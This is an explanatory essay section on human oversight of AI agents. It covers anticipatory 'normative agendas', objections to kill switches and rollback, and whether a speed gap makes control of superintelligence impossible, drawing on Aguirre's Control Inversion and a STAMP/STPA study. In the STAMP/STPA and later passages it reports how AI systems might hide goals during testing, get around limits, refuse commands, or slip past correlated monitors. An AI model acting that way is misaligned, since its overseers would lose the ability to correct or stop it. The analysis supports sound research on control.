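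### Anticipatory oversight

Envelopes work best when people can list the permitted actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, consider work that is harder to specify. Their example is an agent that sorts a research leader's messages, drafts her replies and arranges her meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She would lose most of the agent's benefit if she approved every action, but if she only reviewed the agent's general patterns of behaviour, she could miss a reply that disclosed something confidential.

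Baum and colleagues propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts, containing rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to her. For example, she might forbid it to send unpublished results outside the group and ask to see every message from a journalist. Afterwards, she would inspect the agent's records and the reasons it gave, then revise the agenda.

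The philosophical argument for this is about which reasons a system should respond to. Some are close to a particular action, such as the reason to brake now. Others are more distant, such as a driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car can brake and merge well without driving in a way that fits that plan. Intervening in single actions mostly addresses the close reasons, but people can state the distant ones in an agenda. Baum and colleagues also argue that whoever sets the agenda must answer for what the agent does, even if they are not at fault, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions.

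They present this as an addition to real-time intervention and think it arguably fits Article 14. It is least useful against a serious first mistake, because a revised agenda might prevent a second leak of unpublished results but cannot recall the first email. An agent can also misread or ignore a written value. For irreversible actions, the research leader would need a separate program to enforce her rules.

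### Objections to kill switches and rollback

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that emergency stops and rollback will work well for AI agents. Someone must foresee the event that should trigger an automatic kill switch, and agents often meet situations that nobody foresaw. Rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Oversight also costs money and reduces the autonomy that makes agents useful.

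But a trigger can work without identifying the fault. Nobody at Knight Capital foresaw that old code would start trading, but an automatic limit on the firm's position would have stopped it. Designers can also list the actions an agent may take and block everything else, including actions they didn't foresee. These methods work when a program can measure the harm or recognise the type of action, but less well when an agent allowed to send email reveals a secret in an ordinary-looking message.

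The stop must also be independent of the agent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends a last-resort halt that does not rely on the AI models it guards, because an attacker who has compromised those models may also have compromised their checks. A simple separate program can trigger the halt without waiting for a person, but someone still has to choose the program's thresholds and take responsibility for them.

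The reply about rollback is largely a concession to the objection. Narrow permissions and delays like Railway's can cover actions that an organisation cannot reverse, but they make the agent less useful. Payments and messages are often hard to reverse, and an agent that needed approval for each one would do much of its work at human speed. Advance limits are therefore most practical for narrow tasks with few irreversible steps.

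### Would a large speed gap make control impossible?

*Control Inversion*, a paper by Anthony Aguirre, makes the much stronger claim that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would take power away from the people who build it. Aguirre is executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology and announced the paper in its *FLI Newsletter November 2025* (2025).

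Aguirre defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people would lose a contest with a faster and more capable system. He thinks that even if the system's goals matched theirs, differences in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make control "either impossible or meaningless". He adds that competition and economic pressure encourage people to hand over decisions and weaken safeguards.

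Aguirre illustrates the problem with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or ten 40-hour working weeks. In his newsletter *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic writes that the staff mean well but cannot keep waiting for her, so they find ways around her and make more of the decisions themselves (Clark, 2025). Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

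Suppose the company faces 100 decisions in each of its own days, which amounts to 5,000 in each of the chief executive's days. If she worked for eight hours and made every decision herself, she would have less than six seconds for each. If the staff referred only one in 1,000 to her, she would have about 96 minutes for each of five decisions, but the company would wait 80 of its own hours for each answer.

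Because of the speed gap, she has to delegate and set rules for urgent matters in advance. She can still direct the company if her staff refer the right decisions to her, report honestly and follow her instructions, which depends on their goals and honesty. She also needs to understand the decisions. If she can only approve whatever her staff recommend, her control is meaningless however much time she has.

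Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) give a more cautious version of the argument in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They use a method from safety engineering that treats safety as a control problem, in which a controller, here a person, receives information about a process and acts to keep it within safe limits. One failure they list is "Control algorithm is too slow". If an AI system acts much faster than the person, the person may have to predict what it will do instead of reacting, and those predictions may be poor.

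Barrett and colleagues say that a speed gap can erode control, but they don't claim that it must end control. They leave open whether their method applies to superintelligence. They also list failures with other causes. People may depend on a system too much to switch it off. The system may have different goals from the people using it, or hide its goals during testing. It may even refuse a command because it understands the command's purpose better than the person who gave it.

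People already direct software that is much faster than they are. On the London Stock Exchange, the fastest measured reaction was more than 8,000 times faster than a person's, but trading firms and exchanges can still set limits in advance. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* includes a similar objection, that owning far superior software does not generally seem to disempower people, even when it makes many decisions while carrying out their wishes.

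This is good evidence against the claim that speed alone makes control impossible. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because trading programs do narrow tasks and do not try to deceive the people who supervise them.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* adds that AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the risks themselves. Fast monitoring programs could watch a fast agent, but *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that similar AI models may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake in 1 per cent of cases and its monitor misses 10 per cent of mistakes. If their failures are independent, a dangerous mistake goes undetected in 0.1 per cent of cases. If the monitor misses the same mistakes that the agent makes, the figure could be as high as 1 per cent, the same as with no monitor.

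Speed most directly threatens two of the five abilities in Aguirre's definition, overriding decisions and shutting the system down, because people must do both before the harm is complete. They can set limits and change goals beforehand, but those measures fail if the system finds a way around the limits, conceals its goals or is too complex for anyone to specify safe behaviour. As well as speed, Aguirre's conclusion depends on these assumptions about the system's capability, its goals and how well people understand it, and on his claim that competition will weaken safeguards.

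Aguirre allows that control of superintelligence might be possible in theory through formally verified systems, which are mathematically proven to have certain properties. Developers would have to expand these systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care, which he says would require a near-complete reversal of current practice. If verification could work, then speed alone does not make control impossible. But a proof covers only the properties that people specify, and nobody has an agreed specification of safe behaviour for a system that can act almost anywhere. *Control Inversion* makes no policy recommendations, but in an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argued against building superintelligence at all.
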